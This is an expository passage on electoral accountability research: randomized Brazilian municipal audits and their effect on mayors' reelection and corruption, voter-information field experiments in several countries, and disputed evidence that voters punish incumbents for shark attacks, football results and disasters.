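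The lottery decided which towns the CGU audited before Brazil's municipal elections in October 2004 and which it audited afterwards. Ferraz and Finan could use the later reports to measure the corruption of mayors whom voters had judged without that information. They could then compare mayors with the same number of violations, only some of whom faced voters who might have heard about them. Simply comparing mayors caught in scandals with other mayors would be less reliable, because scandals may come to light mainly where the opposition is already strong and the mayor is more likely to lose anyway.

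The audits covered money that towns received from 2001 to 2003, and mayors had not expected the programme. The comparison therefore measures how voters responded to the reports, separately from any effect the audits had on mayors' honesty.

### What voters did with the reports

Ferraz and Finan studied 373 first-term mayors who could run again. The CGU published reports on 205 of them before the election and on the other 168 after it. Ferraz and Finan counted each case of rigged procurement, diverted money or inflated prices as a violation.

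On average, publishing a report before the election made no clear difference to whether a mayor was reelected. About 40% won another term whether their reports came out before or after the election. But early publication helped mayors with clean reports and hurt corrupt ones. Among mayors whose reports came out before the election, 53% of those with no violations won, compared with about 20% of those with three. Among mayors whose reports came out later, the rate stayed close to 40% at almost every level of corruption.

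In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, a report with $v$ violations changes a mayor's chance of re-election, in percentage points, by

$$6.8 - 7.0\,v.$$

A clean report raises a mayor's chance of reelection by about 7 percentage points, one violation leaves it unchanged, and three lower it by about 14. Ferraz and Finan conclude that voters already expected about one violation and revised their opinion of a mayor when the report was better or worse than that. Voters who use a politician's record to judge his type would behave this way. But voters who had decided to punish any mayor with more than one violation would have voted the same way, so the election results cannot establish whether voters were selecting good mayors or punishing bad ones.

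The audthe results also cannot show whether voters objected to dishonesty or to incompetence, because a mayor who gets caught may seem bad at his job. Ferraz and Finan think incompetence is the less likely explanation. They found that the number of violations was unrelated to a mayor's education. It was also unrelated to his chance of winning where voters had not seen an audit report.

The preferred estimate is imprecise. It excludes 11 towns with more than five violations, and even then the effect of each violation is significant only at the 10% level. When those towns are included, a straight-line estimate falls to 3.8 percentage points per violation and is no longer significant. A curve fits the full sample better and implies that three violations lowered a mayor's chance of reelection by about 18 percentage points. Most of the estimates indicate that voters punished mayors with two or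 three violations, but the size of the punishment is uncertain.

### Why radio mattered

Few people in small Brazilian towns read newspapers, and television carried little local news. Local AM radio stations did cover local news, and many had call-in programmes on which listeners complained about public services. About a quarter of the towns in the study had such a station. The table shows Ferraz and Finan's full-sample estimates of how publishing an audit report before the election changed a mayor's chance of winning, in percentage points.

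| | No local station | One local station |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 5.9 lower | 17 higher |
| Three violations | 3.7 lower | 16.1 lower |

Audit reports, good or bad, made little difference to mayors' chances of reelection in municipalities without a local radio station. Where there was a station, clean mayors gained about as much as corrupt mayors lost, although both effects are significant only at the 10% level.

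Radio stations, unlike audits, were not assigned by lottery, so towns with stations might have reacted more strongly for another reason. The difference between towns with and without stations remained when Ferraz and Finan also allowed the effect of a report to vary with a town's literacy, income, inequality and population density, and with whether it had a judge. They found no such difference for newspapers or television.

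Rival candidates also spread the news. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, a challenger publicised the auditors' report with pamphlets and a large screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the CGU.

Some mayors with bad reports still won, including a little under 30% of those with four or more violations. Brazilians have a saying for such politicians, *rouba, mas faz* ("he steals, but he gets things done"). The study does not measure what these mayors had achieved, so it cannot show how many voters accepted corruption for that reason. Other voters may never have heard about the report, as the radio results suggest, or may have thought the challenger was no better.

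### Mayors with and without another election

Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the same programme to study the mayors' conduct. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. In 476 towns audited before the 2004 election, 270 mayors were in their first term and 206 in their second. First-term mayors had lost or stolen 5.5% of the audited money through corruption, and second-term mayors 7.4%. By Ferraz and Finan's calculation, the first-term share was 27% lower. After they allowed for other differences between the mayors and their towns, the gap grew to 2.7 percentage points, or about 150,000 reais in an average town.

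If elections worked only by selecting honest people, second-term mayors should steal less than first-term mayors. The threat of dismissal can reverse this. In the first example of the hundred towns, 70% of first-term mayors provided good roads, but only 57% of those re-elected would do so again. If only 15 of the 60 bad mayors had provided good roads in their first term, the figures would have been 55% for first-term mayors and 73% for second-term mayors. The Brazilian gap therefore suggests that the threat of dismissal reduced theft more than any selection of honest mayors did.

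Voters might also have selected the wrong people, since the skills that win elections may also help a mayor steal. Or mayors might learn to steal with practice. In either case, second-term mayors would steal more even if no mayor feared the voters. The lottery cannot rule out these explanations, because it decided which towns the auditors visited, not which mayors were in their second term. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared second-term mayors with several narrower groups. The table shows how much more of the audited money second-term mayors stole, in percentage points.

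| First-term mayors in the comparison | Extra share stolen by second-term mayors |
|---|---|
| All | 2.7 |
| Those who had beaten an incumbent, allowing for the margin of victory | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| Those who went on to win re-election in 2004 | 4.0 |
| Those who had been mayor before | 3.8 |
| Those who had been mayor or a local legislator before | 2.7 |

The second row relies on close elections in 2000. Towns where the incumbent barely won should be much like towns where the incumbent barely lost, except that the former have a second-term mayor and the latter a newcomer. The third row compares mayors who had all shown that they could win re-election. The audits had helped honest mayors win in 2004, which would exaggerate this gap, so Ferraz and Finan also predicted who would have won without the reports. The gap was then 3.4 points. The last two rows compare mayors with more similar experience.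 The last estimate and the lowest one in the second row are not statistically significant, but all the estimates point in the same direction.

Two other patterns are hard to explain by experience. The gap disappeared where the mayor's party held about 55% of the seats on the local council, which suggests that first-term mayors who felt safe stole as much as those who could not run. First-term mayors became better at winning federal grants for public works as the election approached. In their first year, they were 5.8 percentage points less likely than second-term mayors to get one, but by the election year the difference had moved 14 points in their favour. If experience were the main influence, second-term mayors should have kept their lead.

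### When information weakens the threat

Local media had a different effect on mayors' conduct from the one they had on votes. In towns with no radio station or newspaper, second-term mayors stole 9.8 points more of the audited money than first-term mayors. In towns with either, the gap was only 1.4 points. Second-term mayors stole less where there were local media, but first-term mayors stole more. (The study's conclusion describes the result the other way round, but its abstract and its estimates agree on this direction.)

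Besley's model of the mayor and the bribe can explain this. Suppose there is a probability $\tau$ that voters learn a mayor's type before the election, whatever he does. A bad mayor who refuses a bribe then wins re-election only if they do not learn it, so he refuses only if

$$r \le (1-\tau)\,\beta(E+\mu).$$

With no salary and a discount factor of 0.9, a bad mayor refuses 45% of bribes when $\tau$ is zero but only 22.5% when $\tau$ is one half. When $\tau$ is higher, more bad mayors steal in their first term, but voters also remove more of them, as with the reforms that Besley and Smart studied.

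The model predicts the opposite if the media reveal what a mayor has done rather than what type he is. He then has more to lose by stealing, and the gap between first and second terms should widen. The Brazilian figures fit the version in which the media reveal a mayor's type, but only about 80 of the towns had no local media, and those towns may have differed in other ways.

The 2008 and 2011 results also leave it unclear why first-term mayors would steal less, since corrupt mayors won as often as honest ones where no report came out before the election. Mayors with safe seats may have stolen the most, so that their popularity hid the votes that theft cost them. Or mayors may have avoided theft that voters would notice, such as theft that left a school unfinished, and taken money where nobody would notice. Neither study settles which explanation is right.

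### Fear of courts and fear of voters

Because the CGU drew from the same pool each time, it sometimes picked a town it had already audited. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared these towns with others being audited for the first time. The towns with an earlier audit were chosen at random, and both groups faced the same risk of another. Corruption was 8% lower in the towns with an earlier audit.

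Mayors did not know how many more audit lotteries the government would hold, so they could learn from an audit that the risk was higher than they had thought. An audit could therefore reduce later corruption by deterring mayors, as well as by helping voters choose better ones. In the 2017 manuscript of their study, Avis, Ferraz and Finan report that an additional audit in a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5% in towns with local media. Better selection by voters is unlikely to explain this, since voters there had learned nothing new about their own mayor from the neighbouring audit.

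Mayors who expect an audit may fear both losing an election and being prosecuted. A past audit made legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, 20% more likely. To separate the two fears, Avis and colleagues estimated a model in which audits can help voters choose better, attract better candidates, or make mayors more afraid of voters or of legal consequences. They attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences and find less support for the other explanations.

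That share depends on the model. The model also predicts that if mayors thought an audit 10% more likely, corruption would fall by 14.6% among first-term mayors and by 9.3% among second-term mayors. Second-term mayors don't face re-election, so in the model their response comes from the risk of legal penalties. First-term mayors face that risk and could also lose the next election. Making legal penalties 10% heavier would reduce corruption by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% fall among second-term mayors when audits seem more likely.

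In May 2009, the CGU also tested the threat of an audit by telling 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. According to Avis and colleagues, Zamboni and Litschig found that this warning reduced the share of local procurement involving waste or corruption by about 20%. The audits were due two years before the next municipal elections, so fear of the courts is a likely reason, though mayors may also have worried that voters would remember the results.

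Audits may work less well when politicians can foresee them. Avis and colleagues contrast Brazil with Puerto Rico, where Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe found that audit reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption only temporarily.

The studies give different weight to elections because they look at different stages of control. Voters used the reports to choose between candidates, and the prospect of an election restrained first-term mayors before any report was published. Once the audits had begun, further improvement seems to have come mostly from the threat of legal action. Even a few prosecutions were enough to restrain a mayor who overestimated the risk. Avis and colleagues find that telling every town about its neighbours' audits would have little overall effect, because some mayors would learn that the risk was lower than they had feared.

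### Theft that auditors may miss

Mayors under threat might steal in ways that are harder to see. Ferraz and Finan tested this in 2011 with a separate count of less visible violations, such as contracts with too few bidders or health money spent on teachers' salaries. If first-term mayors had only changed their methods, they should have committed more of these violations. Their rate was 3% higher, which could easily be chance, but the estimate is imprecise and the true rate could be up to about 16% higher. Avis and colleagues also looked for evidence that mayors had learned from audits how to hide corruption better and found none. But both tests rely on what auditors recorded, so neither can detect theft that left no trace in the accounts or on the building site.

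The audits did not reduce this kind of mismanagement either. Voters may not notice a contract with too few bidders if the school gets built, and the legal penalties may be light.

Estimates of theft also depend on how researchers classify the auditors' reports. Ferraz and Finan's 2011 figures imply that corruption took about 6% of the audited money, while Avis and colleagues estimate that towns diverted 30%. Comparisons between mayors within one study are therefore more reliable than any estimate of total theft.

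Voters also cannot remove everyone who handles the money. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, used the same lotteries to study senior municipal officials. These officials stayed in their posts after an audit, even when auditors had found strong evidence of corruption.

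## Experiments that told voters how their politicians had performed

Brazil's lottery determined when the auditors' findings came out, but not which voters heard about them. Experiments can test the effect of information more directly. Researchers choose some voters or neighbourhoods at random, tell them how their politicians have performed, and compare their votes with everyone else's. If voters keep bad incumbents only because they lack information, those who receive it should vote against bad incumbents and continue to support good ones.

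### Six trials with a common design

Individual experiments of this kind had given mixed results, and journals are more likely to publish those that find an effect. To address both problems, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, coordinated seven trials in six countries, registered their hypotheses and methods before they saw any data, and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. The project was the first round of Metaketa, a programme run by the research network Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP). The trial in India was not completed, which left six trials in five countries.

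| Trial | What voters learned about | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Benin | Their deputy's activity in the National Assembly | Official reports of the assembly |
| Brazil | Irregularities in the town's accounts | Audits |
| Burkina Faso | The quality of municipal services | A survey by the researchers |
| Mexico | Misuse of money by the municipal government | Audits |
| Uganda, first trial | Candidates' policies and experience | Expert assessments |
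| Uganda, second trial | Irregularities in local budgets | Audits |

Voters received this information privately, by flyer, text message or video, in the two months before an election. Each message also compared the politician's performance with that of others in the region or country.

The same fact can be good news to one voter and bad news to another. In most of the trials, researchers therefore first asked voters what they believed, using the same scale on which they would later report the facts. If $P$ is what a voter believed about a politician's performance and $Q$ is what the researchers reported, the news was good if

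$$Q > P, \qquad\text{or if}\qquad Q = P \;\text{ and }\; Q > \text{the median},$$

and otherwise bad. In Benin, for example, a voter might have believed that her deputy took part in debates "much more" than other deputies. If the records showed that he took part only "a little more", this was bad news for her, even though he was more active than most. The Mexican trial had no survey beforehand, so there the researchers counted any report better than the median as good news.

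Voters had much to learn, since their beliefs about their politicians' performance were barely correlated with the facts. Across the trials, the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

### Almost no change in votes

In the combined analysis of 24,007 voters, good news raised the share who voted for the incumbent by an estimated 0.6 percentage points and bad news raised it by 0.4 points, but neither effect is distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.2 for good news, and from a fall of 2.8 to a rise of 3.5 for bad news. No single trial showed a significant effect on vote choice, and the combined effect on turnout was also close to zero.

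These results rule out a large average effect but not a small one. The trials had an 80% chance of detecting an effect that changed about 5 votes in every 100. If bad news had moved 2.8 voters in every 100 from the incumbent to a single challenger, the gap between the two would have changed by 5.6 points, which can decide a close race. Ferraz and Finan measured Brazilian mayors' chances of winning, which can change a lot when only a few votes move, so their results differ less from these than they seem to.

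Dunning and colleagues also repeated their analysis in 18,886 ways, for instance by leaving out one trial at a time, to check whether their result depended on the choices they had made. The effect on vote choice was significant in fewer than 1% of these versions, and the effect of bad news on turnout was significant in about 10%. The missing Indian trial is unlikely to have changed the overall result, because it would have needed an effect of at least 17 points to make the combined effect of good news significant.

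### Where the information lost its force

Information can change a vote only if the voter receives it, understands it, changes their opinion of the politician and acts on that new opinion. Dunning and colleagues looked for the step that had failed. How well voters understood the messages varied greatly between trials, and in some there was little sign that they had taken them in. On average, the messages did not change what voters thought of politicians' honesty or effort. The messages therefore failed mostly because they did not lower voters' opinions of bad incumbents, rather than because voters thought worse of an incumbent and voted for him anyway.

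Distrust of the source does not seem to explain why votes did not change, because the messages had no more effect on voters who found the source credible. The effect on votes also did not depend on whether a voter shared the politician's ethnic group or party or had a patronage tie to him, or on how competitive the election was. Some politicians may have tried to undermine bad news about themselves, but votes also stayed the same in trials with no sign that they had.

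Three of the teams also presented the information at public gatherings, where voters could see that others were learning the same thing. Good news presented this way had a large effect on votes, though mainly because of one trial, and bad news still had no effect. In Uganda, text messages about budget irregularities affected how people voted for district councillors but not for the district chairperson.

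Dunning and colleagues conclude that ordinary information campaigns of this kind may be too weak to influence voters. They add that if people are slow to revise their beliefs, this casts doubt on the many theories in which voters want information and use it to control politicians. The voters in the hundred towns, for example, revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule as soon as they see the roads.

### Why people punish corruption in surveys

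Survey experiments suggest that voters are not simply indifferent to corruption. In these experiments, researchers describe an imaginary candidate, tell only some respondents that he is corrupt, and ask everyone whether they would vote for him. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) combined the results of many survey and field experiments. Corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points of support in survey experiments and none in field experiments, which involve real elections.

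Incerti thinks both figures may fail to show how voters would respond if they all knew the facts. In a survey, people may give the answer that sounds respectable, and rejecting an imaginary candidate has no consequences for them. In a field experiment, some people never receive or read the leaflet. If a third of voters read it and the incumbent loses 6 points among them, he loses only 2 points overall.

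A voter in a real election who rejects a corrupt incumbent must accept someone else. She may have to give up her party, the policies she wants or a mayor who gets roads built, and the challenger may be no better. Some survey experiments include these trade-offs by asking people to choose between two candidates who differ in several ways at once. Incerti recommends using such experiments to compare realistic candidates, rather than to measure the effect of corruption on its own.

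The same kind of news may affect some candidates and not others partly because of their party. *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (Chong, De La O and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that de Figueiredo, Hidalgo and Kasahara ran during a Brazilian election in 2008. Voters who learned of the left-wing candidate's record of wrongdoing were less likely to vote, even though voting is compulsory there. News of the centre-right candidate's record had no effect.

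### Leaflets that cost every party votes

Chong and colleagues ran an experiment in Mexico, where the quality of the challengers may have mattered more. Before the 2009 municipal elections, they worked in 12 municipalities that federal auditors had examined. In 150 voting precincts, distributors delivered flyers door to door that showed what percentage of a federal infrastructure grant the mayor had spent corruptly. The figure ranged from 1% to 100% and averaged 30%. Another 300 precincts received flyers that described the same grant without mentioning corruption, to separate the effect of the corruption figure from the effect of receiving a flyer. Parties could not respond in their canvassing, because the law bars them from campaigning in the last days before an election.

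The corruption flyers lowered turnout by 1.3 percentage points, from 52% of registered voters. The governing party lost 0.4 points and the challengers lost 0.9. Because the challengers had started with twice as many votes, each side lost about 2.5% of its supporters. The governing party's share of the votes cast therefore stayed at 33%, and on balance its rivals came no closer to winning.

Chong and colleagues suggest that news of serious corruption made voters doubt all politicians, including the challengers. In three of the municipalities, the challenger was a state legislator. Only 17% of respondents approved of the state legislature, compared with 33% for mayors. The flyers lowered challengers' support by 3.6 points in those municipalities and 0.6 points elsewhere. This fits the explanation, but challengers' jobs were not randomly assigned, and three municipalities are too few to rule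 out other differences.

The flyers' effect on turnout did not rise steadily with the amount of corruption they reported. Turnout fell by 7.1 points in municipalities where the flyers reported that mayors had misspent more than two-thirds of the money, but there were only two of these. It hardly changed where the reported share was between one-third and two-thirds, and fell by 1.8 points where the share was lower. In a survey after the election, voters thought their municipal government more dishonest only where the reported corruption was highest. Disillusionment may therefore explain the large fall in turnout in those two municipalities, but it does not explain the smaller fall where the flyers had not changed voters' opinion of their government.

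### What voters expected before the news

In *Priors Rule*, Larreguy, Marshall and colleagues (2022) explain such mixed results by what voters already believed. In their model, a voter compares how much public money she expects each party to misuse. News about the party in power changes her vote only if it differs from what she expected, and she votes only if the difference between the parties is large enough to justify the effort.

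Suppose people vote only when they expect one party to misspend at least 4 percentage points more of the budget than the other. One voter expects the party in power to misspend 20% and the challenger 28%. Another expects 50% from the party in power and 45% from the challenger. Both receive the same leaflet reporting how much the party in power misspent, and each moves her estimate for that party halfway towards the reported figure.

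| Misspending reported in the leaflet | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| No leaflet | Party in power | Challenger |
| 10% | Party in power | Party in power |
| 30% | Stays at home | Party in power |
| 40% | Stays at home | Stays at home |
| 60% | Challenger | Challenger |

A leaflet that reports 30% lowers the first voter's opinion of the party in power and raises the second's, so the party loses one vote and gains another. An experimenter who did not know what each voter had expected would find no effect on the party's vote, even though both voters had changed their minds.

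The table also shows why moderately surprising news can lower turnout while very surprising news does not. At 40%, neither voter sees enough difference between the parties to vote. At 60%, both see enough to turn out for the challenger. But suppose the first voter takes 60% as a sign that corruption is normal in her town, and now expects 38% from the challenger as well. She expects 40% from the party in power, so the difference is only 2 points and she stays at home. Chong and colleagues interpret their result this way. Larreguy and colleagues think the voters in that experiment may instead have expected very high corruption, so that the flyers made some of the challengers' supporters less eager to remove the party in power.

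They tested their model in Mexico's 2015 municipal elections, in what became the Mexican trial of Metaketa. Leaflets went to up to 200 households in each treated precinct and reported what share of a grant for the poor the municipal government had misspent, which averaged 21%. The leaflets raised the governing party's share of the vote by 2 percentage points. The party gained mainly where the audit had found little wrong, where voters had already thought badly of it, and where the leaflet most improved their opinion of it. Turnout fell by about 1 point where the reported figure was between 20% and 30%, and rose by about half a point where it was zero or above 50%.

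The average gain of 2 points needs another explanation, because the leaflets did not change voters' average estimate of how much money the party misused. EGAP's *The Effect of Incumbent Malfeasance Revelations*, a summary of the trial, infers that voters' beliefs had been pessimistic but accurate. Larreguy and colleagues think that the leaflets made voters surer of what they already believed, and that cautious voters prefer a party they feel sure about. They had to estimate prior beliefs from post-election interviews with voters who had not received a leaflet, so they know what people in a municipality tended to expect but not what each voter expected.

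The Metaketa analysis shows no such gain in Mexico because it uses voters' survey answers, while the 2-point figure comes from official precinct results. The Mexican team considers the official results more reliable because the method for keeping survey answers secret confused many respondents.

These voters seem to have been choosing between parties more than punishing past conduct. A voter who punished any government that misspent more than 25% would react the same way to a leaflet reporting 30%, whatever she had expected. In Mexico, the response depended on expectations, as it should if voters use the news to judge which party will govern better. But voters could still have been punishing the government if their standard was the level they thought normal. They could not punish the mayor himself in either experiment, because Mexican mayors could not run for re-election at the time.

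Prior beliefs cannot fully explain why the other Metaketa trials found no effect. Dunning and colleagues separated voters who received good news from those who received bad news, so the two responses should not have cancelled out. The effect also did not grow with the gap between what voters had believed and what they were told. For some voters in the bad-news group, the message only confirmed a low opinion, which would weaken the average response, but others learned something worse than they expected. Weak challengers could explain why those voters did not switch candidates, but not why their opinion of the incumbent stayed the same. Most of the messages probably made too little impression to test whether voters would punish a politician they knew to be bad.

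### News that reaches many voters at once

A radio or television station can repeat a story for days, and its listeners know that others have heard it too. Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2020), in *Publicizing Malfeasance*, studied how much this matters when Mexican auditors find that a municipality has misspent federal money. They compared findings published before and after an election, as Ferraz and Finan did in Brazil. Places with more media usually differ in other ways, so they also compared neighbouring precincts in the same municipality that could receive different numbers of stations because of hills or antenna power.

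Each additional local station raised the governing party's vote by up to 0.6 percentage points where auditors had found no unauthorised spending. Where the party was among the worst quarter for spending money meant for the poor on other people, each additional station lowered its vote by about 1 point. The average precinct in this mostly urban sample received 18 local stations, so the combined effect could be large, though the eighteenth station may have less effect than the first.

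Stations from outside the municipality did not have this effect. In the one-third of precincts that received 20 or more outside stations, additional local stations made no significant difference either, probably because people spent less time listening to local news. Local stations generally mattered more when most of their audience lived in the municipality, which gave the stations more reason to cover its mayor.

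These effects are larger than those of most leaflet campaigns, but it is unclear which feature of broadcasting is responsible. Broadcasts reach more people than leaflets and may present a story better. They may also help voters coordinate. A voter who dislikes the party in power may support a particular challenger only if she expects others to do the same, and a public broadcast can create that expectation even if she learns nothing new about the party from it.

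Attempts to produce this coordination on a small scale have had limited success. In *Does the Content and Mode of Delivery of Information Matter*, Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2024) used a loudspeaker so that voters would know their neighbours had heard about the information too. This made the information common knowledge, but voters did not coordinate much more. Adding a comparison with other politicians did not help either, probably because it did little to change voters' beliefs.

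In the 2015 leaflet trial, voters in precincts with close social ties coordinated their votes behind challengers. Larreguy and colleagues report that this happened where voters already believed the challengers were less corrupt than the party in power. The leaflets seem to have given these voters a chance to act together on an opinion they already held.

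## Whether voters punish incumbents for events beyond their control

Most of the leaflets in those experiments changed few votes, although they gave voters facts about their politicians' performance. Yet some political scientists argue that voters do react to events that no politician could have prevented. Ferejohn's voter dismisses mayors after harsh winters because she cannot tell bad luck from idleness. These political scientists make a more serious charge, that voters punish incumbents even when they can see that the event was bad luck. Achen and Bartels (2016) argue in *Blind Retrospection* that such voting makes elections worse at both selecting leaders and sanctioning them.

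### Sharks off the Jersey Shore

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in or near two coastal counties of New Jersey. Most scientists had believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked, so the news spread widely, and shore resorts were 75% vacant in high season. President Woodrow Wilson ran for re-election that November. Achen and Bartels compared his vote share in four beach counties with his share in the rest of the state, allowing for how each county had voted in 1912. They estimate that the attacks reduced his vote share in the beach counties by about 3 percentage points.

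Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, looked at all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimate that an attack lowered the incumbent party's vote in the county where it happened by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across ten versions of this test, no estimate exceeded one point in either direction, and only one was statistically significant, which could easily be chance.

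Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, reply that they never claimed shark attacks in general affect elections. The 1916 attacks caused heavy economic losses, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. Achen and Bartels suspect that the vast majority of other attacks did not meet these conditions. Their reply is fair, but it narrows the claim. If voters punish a president only when people blame him for his response, they may be judging the response, which he controlled.

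The 1916 estimate also depends on how researchers treat a few counties. The table shows Fowler and Hall's results when they changed one choice at a time.

| Change to the original comparison | Wilson's estimated loss, in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | Yes |
| Include Essex County, which Achen and Bartels had left out | 3.4 | Yes |
| Count only the two counties with attacks as affected | 2.8 | No |
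| Count all coastal counties as affected | 2.1 | No |
| Make no allowance for counties with strong party machines | 2.3 | No |
| Use another scholar's list of machine counties | 2.1 | No |

Achen and Bartels defend their choices with New Jersey's history. Hudson, for example, is a coastal county, but its waterfront had docks and warehouses rather than beach resorts, and the other list of machine counties describes the 1960s. These are good reasons to prefer their version to some of the others. But Fowler and Hall tried 396 combinations of such choices, and the estimate was not statistically significant in 74% of them.

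Achen and Bartels also found that Wilson lost 12.8 points in the beach towns of Ocean County, relative to towns just inland. They had left out Sea Side Park, believing it had split in two. Fowler and Hall found that its boundaries had not changed, and when they included it, the loss fell to 5.6 points and was no longer significant. Across all four beach counties, the beach towns moved 0.4 points towards Wilson. Achen and Bartels respond that Fowler and Hall wrongly assumed modern electoral procedures in their town data, and that correcting this restores the shark effect.

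In their most damaging test, Fowler and Hall compared coastal and inland counties in 593 state results from presidential elections in which no recent shark attack had occurred. In 32% of these results, the difference was at least as large as Achen and Bartels's estimate for 1916, and 27% of the differences were statistically significant, when only 5% should have been. Achen and Bartels object that coasts differ from inland areas for many familiar reasons, and that this does not prove the sharks made no difference. That is true, but for the same reason, results from one stretch of coast in one election cannot show that they did. Research on the case continues, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) examines it together with the damage to tourism.

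Achen and Bartels find in broader evidence, from droughts and wet spells over the whole twentieth century, that voters punished the party in power most of the time, though the effect varied a great deal. They find no punishment for locust plagues or the Spanish flu, and criticise voters for that too. Fowler and Hall object that a test proves little if either result counts against the voters. Achen and Bartels answer that voters punish incumbents for their pain only when someone turns it into a political issue, and that nobody had done so in those two cases.

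### Football results

In *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*, Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010) studied college football results, which, unlike a drought, call for no government response. They estimate that a win by the local team in the ten days before an election gave the incumbent an extra 1.61 percentage points of the vote, and more where the team had stronger support. Their proposed explanation is that a win puts people in a good mood, which they then credit to the government.

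Fowler and Montagnes (2015) accepted the design of Healy and colleagues' football study but thought its result was probably a coincidence. If football affects votes through mood, the effect should be larger where people care more about the game, but Fowler and Montagnes found it was larger where people were less interested. The effect was just as strong when the incumbent was not running, and professional football, which is more popular, had no effect. Healy and colleagues replied that voters are not as consistent as these tests require.

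Graham, Huber, Malhotra and Mo, two of whom had worked on the original study, later published a pre-registered replication that also covered droughts, floods and tornadoes. According to Fowler's *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022), they added new football data to the old, and the results became weaker but mostly kept the expected direction. This is weak support for the original finding, because a pooled estimate can stay positive even if the new data show no effect. If the original 1.6 points were due to chance, and researchers added a quarter as many new elections with no effect, the combined estimate would still be 1.3 points.

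In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, Fowler and Montagnes argue that most estimates from the new data alone have the opposite sign to the one predicted. They also doubt the results for droughts, floods and tornadoes. The replicators answer that Fowler and Montagnes misclassified some years as new, and that discarding the older data wastes evidence. But they agree that the evidence that irrelevant events influence elections is weaker than earlier research suggested. *Sport and politics do mix, but match results don't swing elections*, published in The Loop, found no such effect in Ireland either, though Irish voters have more personal contact with their politicians than most.

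None of these studies rules out that voters sometimes react to irrelevant events. But the shark result is too fragile to support a general claim, the football result may well be due to chance, and the drought result is disputed.

### What a flood can reveal about a mayor

Even if disasters do cost incumbents votes, voters may be reasoning well. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that a disaster changes what voters can learn about an incumbent. For example, voters who don't blame a mayor for heavy rain can still learn from a flood whether he maintained the drains.

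Suppose that 60% of mayors are good types, compared with 50% of challengers, because mayors have already won an election. In a dry year, voters learn nothing new and re-elect every mayor. In a flood, the drains hold with probability 0.8 under a good mayor and 0.4 under a bad one. If they fail, the chance that the mayor is a good type is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.33.$$

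If the drains fail in a flood, voters replace the mayor with a challenger. If the drains hold, the chance that the mayor is a good type rises to 75%, and voters keep him. So 64% of mayors in flooded towns win re-election, compared with 100% in dry towns. After the election, 66% of mayors in flooded towns are good types, compared with 60% in dry towns. A researcher who saw only the re-election rates might wrongly conclude that voters blame mayors for the weather.

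A flood can also help incumbents. If only 40% of mayors were good types, voters would replace every mayor in a dry year, but after a flood they would keep the 56% whose drains held. The average effect of a disaster on votes is therefore weak evidence of whether voters are rational. It would help to know which incumbents lose, because the voters in this example dismiss only mayors whose drains failed, whereas blind voters would also punish those whose drains held.

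This reply works best for floods and droughts, because governments can prepare for them. It may also apply to Wilson if voters thought he could have done more to protect swimmers. It is hard to apply to football, because voters learn nothing from a game about how a senator does his job. The football study would therefore have been the stronger evidence of irrationality if its result had held up.

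### Errors in the laboratory

Experiments can separate mistakes from inference more cleanly, because the researchers decide what a result can reveal about an incumbent. In *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012) asked about 4,000 people to judge fictional politicians in a series of games. The players gave too much weight to recent performance, and rhetoric could make them focus on how they felt at that moment. They also let a lottery affect their judgement, which is the hardest of these findings to explain as inference because the lottery had nothing to do with the politician.

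Similarly, Healy and colleagues found in a survey that making people more aware of the reasons for their mood reduced the effect of irrelevant events on their opinions. This is what one would expect if people had been mistaking the source of their mood.

These experiments are good evidence that people can make such errors, but they do not show how many votes the errors change in a real election, where voters also consider parties and policies. A bias towards recent events may matter more than reactions to shark attacks or football results, because incumbents can plan for it. If voters remember only the last year of a four-year term, a mayor can neglect the roads for three years and resurface them in the fourth.

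### Rewards for relief but not for preparation

Real disaster spending seems to give incumbents a similar opportunity. Comparing American election results with government disaster spending, Healy and Malhotra (2009) find in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that voters reward the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage by the paper's estimate.

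Suppose a president can spend $10 million on flood barriers for a county. By Healy and Malhotra's estimate, the barriers would prevent about $150 million of damage, but much of that benefit might come after he left office, and building them would win him no votes. If he builds nothing and a flood comes, he can gain votes by sending relief that the barriers would have made unnecessary. Healy and Malhotra conclude that the government invests too little in preparedness because voters respond this way.

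In a comment that The Dish reprinted in *Prevention Isn't Good Politics* (2012), Malhotra said American spending on disaster relief had increased 13 times since 1988. This fits the argument, but relief spending would also rise if disasters became more frequent or more costly. The $15 figure is also an estimate, and the next dollar may prevent less damage than earlier ones did. Governments don't hand out relief at random, so some of the apparent reward could reflect where they chose to send it.

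Voters who reward relief spending but not flood prevention might not be making an error. They can see a relief payment, but until a storm comes they can't easily tell whether a county's flood barriers are strong or weak, and a rational voter cannot reward work she does not know about. Whether or not voters are making an error, the president has the same incentive to spend on relief after a flood rather than on prevention before it.

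### When better voters get worse government

In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) argue that voters who knew more and reasoned better would not necessarily get better government, because politicians change their behaviour when voters change theirs.

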